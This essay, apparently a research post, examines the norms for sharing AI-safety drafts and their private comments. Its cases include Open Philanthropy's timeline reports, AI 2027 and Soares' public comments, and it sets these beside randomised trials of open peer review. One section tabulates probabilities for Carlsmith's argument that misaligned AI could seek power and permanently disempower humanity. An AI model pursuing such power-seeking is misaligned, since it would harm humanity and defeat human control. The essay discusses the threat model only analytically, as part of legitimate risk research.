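A LessWrong commenter who knew the team's work did not believe that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made short timelines respectable. The commenter argued that a large organisation could hardly have changed its policy and polished a report within two months. The team's big reports normally took more than a year, including a slow last stage of expert review, as with Carlsmith's report on AI risk. The engineer added that a basically final version was ready well before ChatGPT. That makes it unlikely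 that ChatGPT changed the contents, but it also means that a nearly finished report stayed private for at least two more months.

The checks may have prevented other mistakes. Still, releasing the spreadsheet early and labelling it a draft, as Cotra did, seems better for a model whose users can change the inputs.

### Did the reports steer funding?

Timing matters more if people act on what is published. Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Cotra's median timeline of about thirty years and Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% for AI catastrophe had controlled funding, at the expense of saner views. He remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's chances of a grant would depend on the worldview in these reports. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had decided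 where substantial money went before ChatGPT. He said that evidence the organisation had tolerated dissent would not change his mind.

One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that thirty years and roughly 10% were fair summaries of the organisation's beliefs around 2020, but thought they had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to fund work for worlds where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. The commenter had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and that person declined to share it because they did not want grantees to adapt to it. Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed high enough to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained.

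Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He argued that a funder who says AI is probably decades away but pays for some papers just in case will get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers know what their funder believes.

These are mostly recollections from people with a stake in the answer. Cotra's interview with Filan is better evidence, because it dates from 2021, before the argument. She said the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. The organisation had already been betting that it did. If she had found no plausible story for the next 30 years, it would have moved towards slower projects, such as working with high school students. This supports Karnofsky's side on how the organisation chose its grants, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint about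 grantees or show what outsiders did after hearing only the median.

Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that other actors would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the hosts remain unnamed. If this account is accurate, outsiders later saw a long median forecast in detail while some of the people advising the funder kept their case for shorter timelines private. Such selective publication can give the public a skewed picture of what experts believe, even if each document is honest.

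In a reply, someone suggested publishing a hash of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing useful about the text but lets the author prove later that they had already written it. Publishing hashes would have helped to settle who believed what in 2018, but nobody would have learned from them at the time that AI might come soon.

### AI 2027 and its title

Cotra's readers at least had the forecasting model as the main text, but *AI 2027* put its timelines model in a supplement that hardly any of its private readers looked at.

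In the late-2025 thread Yudkowsky also criticised the title, which he thought would damage the authors' credibility once 2027 came. He had not told them before the release because he expected that telling them would have no effect. Kokotajlo answered that they had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice before they had a title, and would probably have changed it if he had complained. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have made a mistake. Others defended the title because it attracted attention, and one of those involved said that 2027 was a plausible year, roughly the most likely one, but never a confident prediction.

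Yudkowsky could not have caught a choice in an early interview that the authors had not yet made. They would have had to go back to him with the nearly finished version, and he would have had to believe that they might listen.

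## What to do with the readers' comments

A comment that changes the draft is reflected in the published text. Wei Dai was worried about the comments that the author disagrees with or has no room for. Some of these objections are mistaken, but the public can't check which ones, and an author who has already rejected them is not the best judge.

Thrasymachus was less worried, because commenters can rework a private comment into a public one, although that takes more effort than writing it in public first, and they can stop advising an author who keeps ignoring them. Another participant replied that in practice people don't repost their comments, and that an occasional reminder won't change their incentives. That seems right, because a margin comment depends on the sentence beside it. The author may have rewritten that sentence since, so the commenter would have to explain the old draft before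 objecting to it.

In a LessWrong thread about whether to discuss OpenAI in public, a commenter named Anna said they had once acted as if a benevolent conspiracy were working out which conversations would help, but had come to believe in it less. Anna argued that people need to reason in public because no working private forum spans organisations and keeps a record, as a comment thread does. A Google Doc keeps its comments, but a researcher elsewhere can't find out that someone answered the same objection there two years ago. Another participant preferred one-to-one meetings, arguing that outsiders don't know a company's plans and that hearing bad arguments makes people more resistant to better ones. Meetings may well be the better way to persuade a company, but they leave no record for the next person with the same question.

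Readers seem to value other people's criticism of a paper. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences, some of which publish anonymous reviews. About 75% said they sometimes found it useful to have public reviews or comments on papers they had neither written nor reviewed. The invitations went to people who had taken part in ICLR, the most open of the large conferences, so the sample may favour openness.

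### Publishing reviews with replies

Joe Carlsmith did more than most authors to keep criticism visible. In April 2021 he released a draft report in which he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. His employer, Open Philanthropy, solicited reviews, and Carlsmith published those whose writers agreed, adding some replies in blue. Of the twelve published reviews, ten are by named people, one is by an anonymous software engineer, and one is by an anonymous computer scientist. Eli Lifland's review was added in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

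Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible". Carlsmith put the probabilities in a public table beside each reviewer's main objections, so readers could see where in the argument each reviewer disagreed.

In October 2023 he added the results from 21 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) recruited by the company Good Judgment. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps being true.

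| Step in the argument | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently powerful AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
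| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, and the superforecasters' to about 0.2%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, which differs from their product because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall answer. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much less worried about the second, which the totals alone don't show.

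Carlsmith explained publicly why the forecasters' reviews had changed his view only a little. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions. He also cited a similar tournament in which experts and superforecasters had continued to disagree "even after arguing about it". A participant replied that barely any arguing had happened, at least in their group. Carlsmith would probably not have received that correction if he had answered his reviewers privately.

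This kind of review can be expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' work, or about $11,000 per reviewer, though the contract also paid for forecasts on other questions. Solicited reviews also don't replace the margin comments. In his report, Carlsmith thanks 22 people for early input, and only two of them, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares, are among the ten named reviewers. Most of the other twenty's objections are presumably still private. A solicited review can also appear very late, as Roodman's did.

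### When the commenter publishes

Commenters can publish their side of the exchange if the author agrees. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares reproduced his comments, lightly edited, with Carlsmith's replies inline. He called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% risk estimate was much too low. Soares didn't want to clean up his quick responses to Carlsmith, so Rob Bensinger summarised some of them.

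Soares also published his comments on a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI post by the company's head, Sam Altman. He set them beside the draft and the final version, leaving out some of the draft at Altman's request. According to the draft, releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" having only one shot to get things right. Soares doubted that this would help, and the final version uses "minimize" instead. He also commented that AI capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, and the final version adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Soares concluded that Altman had made room for more points of view but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements.

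Soares suspected that he had been too gentle, because mixing criticism with praise might have made his disagreements seem minor. He added blunter versions for the public. He had privately written "+1" beside a sentence about OpenAI's growing caution, and in the public version he kept the endorsement but added that OpenAI looked likely to get everyone killed. In this one case, the private comments were more guarded than the public ones. One commenter had a simpler explanation: Altman may not have realised Soares wanted a discussion, since many of the comments didn't invite a reply.

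### Opening the document

An author can also open the Google Doc to everyone. Miles Brundage did this in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. He had no time for a long response to Ball's plan for the private governance of AI, so he commented on a Google Doc version of Ball's post. Ball answered some of the comments, and they shared the unfinished exchange.

Brundage had to let everyone add comments so that everyone could see the existing ones, and he warned that this could be a disaster. He advised readers to log out of Google if they didn't want others to see their accounts. He also said he wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had written, as he had mostly been reacting quickly. A warning like that is an easy way to protect a rough comment, although a hostile reader can still quote the comment without it. Ball's post was already public, so neither of them was exposing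 an early draft.

In 2019 Raemon thought Google Docs mainly lacked a button to publish a finished document together with its comments. Dai thought LessWrong's shareable drafts might already allow something similar and asked whether anyone used them, but none of the answers mentioned doing so. Elo had suggested a separate area of the forum for drafts and felt discouraged by the response. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many authors use LessWrong's new editor to get comments on drafts, or how many make those comments public afterwards. Even with better software, authors would still need the commenters' permission, because people who commented for a few colleagues may not want to be quoted.

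### Planning to publish from the start

Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to deal with permission in advance. At the end of 2022 it began hosting discussions about alignment that it meant to publish whenever possible. It invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, as well as some independent researchers. Participants could edit the transcript or veto its release, and Conjecture promised to moderate comments strictly.

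Most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but many checked with their employers and reported that they would not get approval to share their positions publicly. People from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI took part, along with one independent researcher. When Conjecture paused the project, it was about to release its discussions with Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, and the DeepMind discussion was waiting for approval. The OpenAI discussion stayed private because OpenAI had strongly recommended that its employee not publish it.

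Conjecture considered such discouragement harmful, but also thought its own standing in the field had been too low to attract enough interest. One commenter guessed that the employers' reluctance came more from nervous legal or personnel departments than from a real risk of leaking ideas. The employers' reasons are not public, so outsiders can't check this. The safeguards protected the participants, but the objections often came from their employers.

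The project also took a lot of time to organise. An author with a single draft could do something similar with much less work by telling readers in the invitation that their comments will appear with the finished piece unless they object. Some would write less, but they would know who the audience was.

### Hashing a belief that must stay private

An author who can't publish a belief can still publish a hash of it, the short code mentioned earlier. The author writes the statement, adds a long string of random characters, runs the combined text through a standard function such as SHA-512, and posts only the code. To reveal the belief later, the author releases the statement and the random string. Anyone can then rerun the function and check that the codes match.

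The random string is necessary because statements are often easy to guess. If the hidden text were "transformative AI will arrive in" followed by a year, an outsider could hash the sentence for each of the next hundred years and see which code matched. Adding a hundred random characters to the text makes this infeasible. The choice of hash function also matters. When one LessWrong user posted a code made with MD5, an older function, another warned that people can construct two texts with the same MD5 code. The second user also copied the code into a comment in case the first user edited the original post.

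A matching hash shows that the text existed when the hash was posted, but not that the author believed it. Someone could post hashes of ten incompatible forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Another LessWrong post describes a tool that partly solves this by storing an encrypted copy of each claim and releasing it on a fixed date. But whoever runs such a service holds the keys, so the author has to trust them with the secret. An author could also still submit contradictory claims under different names.

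Nobody can criticise a text while only its hash is public, so publishing a hash doesn't help objections improve a draft. It might help the commenter, who could later prove that they raised a problem the author ignored.

### Are critics less frank in public?

The usual objection to making comments public is that people soften their criticism when everyone can read it. Nobody has tested this on drafts in AI safety, but medical journals have run randomised trials of something similar.

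van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, took 125 papers submitted to the BMJ, a general medical journal, and chose two reviewers for each. They picked one of the two at random and asked for consent to reveal that reviewer's name to the paper's author. Of the reviewers asked to be named, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. Editors who did not know which reviews were which rated their quality from 1 to 5. The named reviewers averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06.

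In the next trial, *Effect on peer review* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers who had already agreed to take part that their signed reports might appear on the BMJ's website. The other reviewers' reports went only to the paper's author, as was normal at the journal. Across 471 papers, the editors' scores for the two groups differed by 0.04, and the journal would have considered a difference of 0.4 important. Reviewers who knew their reports might be published spent an average of 182 minutes on them, compared with 157 for the others.

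This is the better comparison for a Google Doc, where the author normally knows who made each comment and publication would change only the audience. But 55% of the 1,039 reviewers approached declined to take part, so the trial included only people willing to be published and probably missed anyone whom publicity would have silenced. Some of the 55% would have declined any request, and van Rooyen and colleagues could not measure how many. According to *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, an article in favour of the policy, only a handful of reviewers a year gave open review as their reason for declining after the BMJ adopted it, but that was before the journal began routinely posting reviews online. The author of a draft might not notice a refusal, because an invited reader who dislikes publicity can leave no comments.

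The quality scores did not measure how critical the reviews were. The reviewers' recommendations are a better guide to that, and neither BMJ trial found a significant difference in them. But at a psychiatry journal, reviewers randomly assigned to sign their reviews recommended rejection 18% of the time, compared with 33% for anonymous reviewers. The signed reviews were also more courteous and scored slightly higher for quality. Only the authors learned the reviewers' names in that trial, so commenters in a private Google Doc may already be going easy on the author.

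Showing commenters' names to other readers can also affect the discussion and its outcome. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a 2022 AI conference that hid reviewers' names from one another on about half the papers. Reviewers wrote roughly 10% more discussion posts when names were hidden, though this result was borderline. When names were visible, the final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores. These findings support Evan R. Murphy's suggestion of letting commenters hide their names. They give less support to the worry that visible names keep newcomers quiet, since junior reviewers posted about equally often either way.

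In the survey by Rao and colleagues, about 80% of reviewers said that open reviewing did not change how critical they were, 12% said it made them more critical, and 6% said less. The reviewers' names were hidden from the public. Among those who still strongly feared being identified, 26% reported being less critical and 17% more. Some wanted to avoid public fights, and others worried that harsh words would hurt the authors' chances at another conference.

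It may therefore help to publish criticism without requiring names. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five journals that published reviews but let reviewers remain anonymous. Publication had no significant effect on reviewers' recommendations, or on their willingness to review after accounting for a decline that similar journals shared. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named, and their recommendations were noticeably more positive, probably because people were more willing to sign a kind review. An author who publishes only signed comments could end up with a flattering selection.

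Journal reviewers, unlike draft readers, write a formal report whether or not anyone will publish it, so the extra 25 minutes in the BMJ trial are weak evidence of how long it would take to polish a rough margin comment. The BMJ also has a very large pool of reviewers, and van Rooyen and colleagues called for similar studies at smaller, specialist journals, as they had in their earlier trial. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the research, found that naming reviewers generally has neutral to positive effects on quality, but it also describes a simulation in which quality fell when reviewers were competing and very aware of status. The researchers who ran the simulation concede that it is highly hypothetical, but its conditions are a lot like those of a small field in which a critic may later need a grant, a job or the next invitation from the person whose draft they are criticising.

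Authors could add an appendix that lists the main objections they rejected, without naming the commenters, and explains why they rejected them. Before publication, the commenters could check that the appendix describes their objections fairly. This would take about an afternoon. Readers who found a rejected objection convincing could then discuss it in public.
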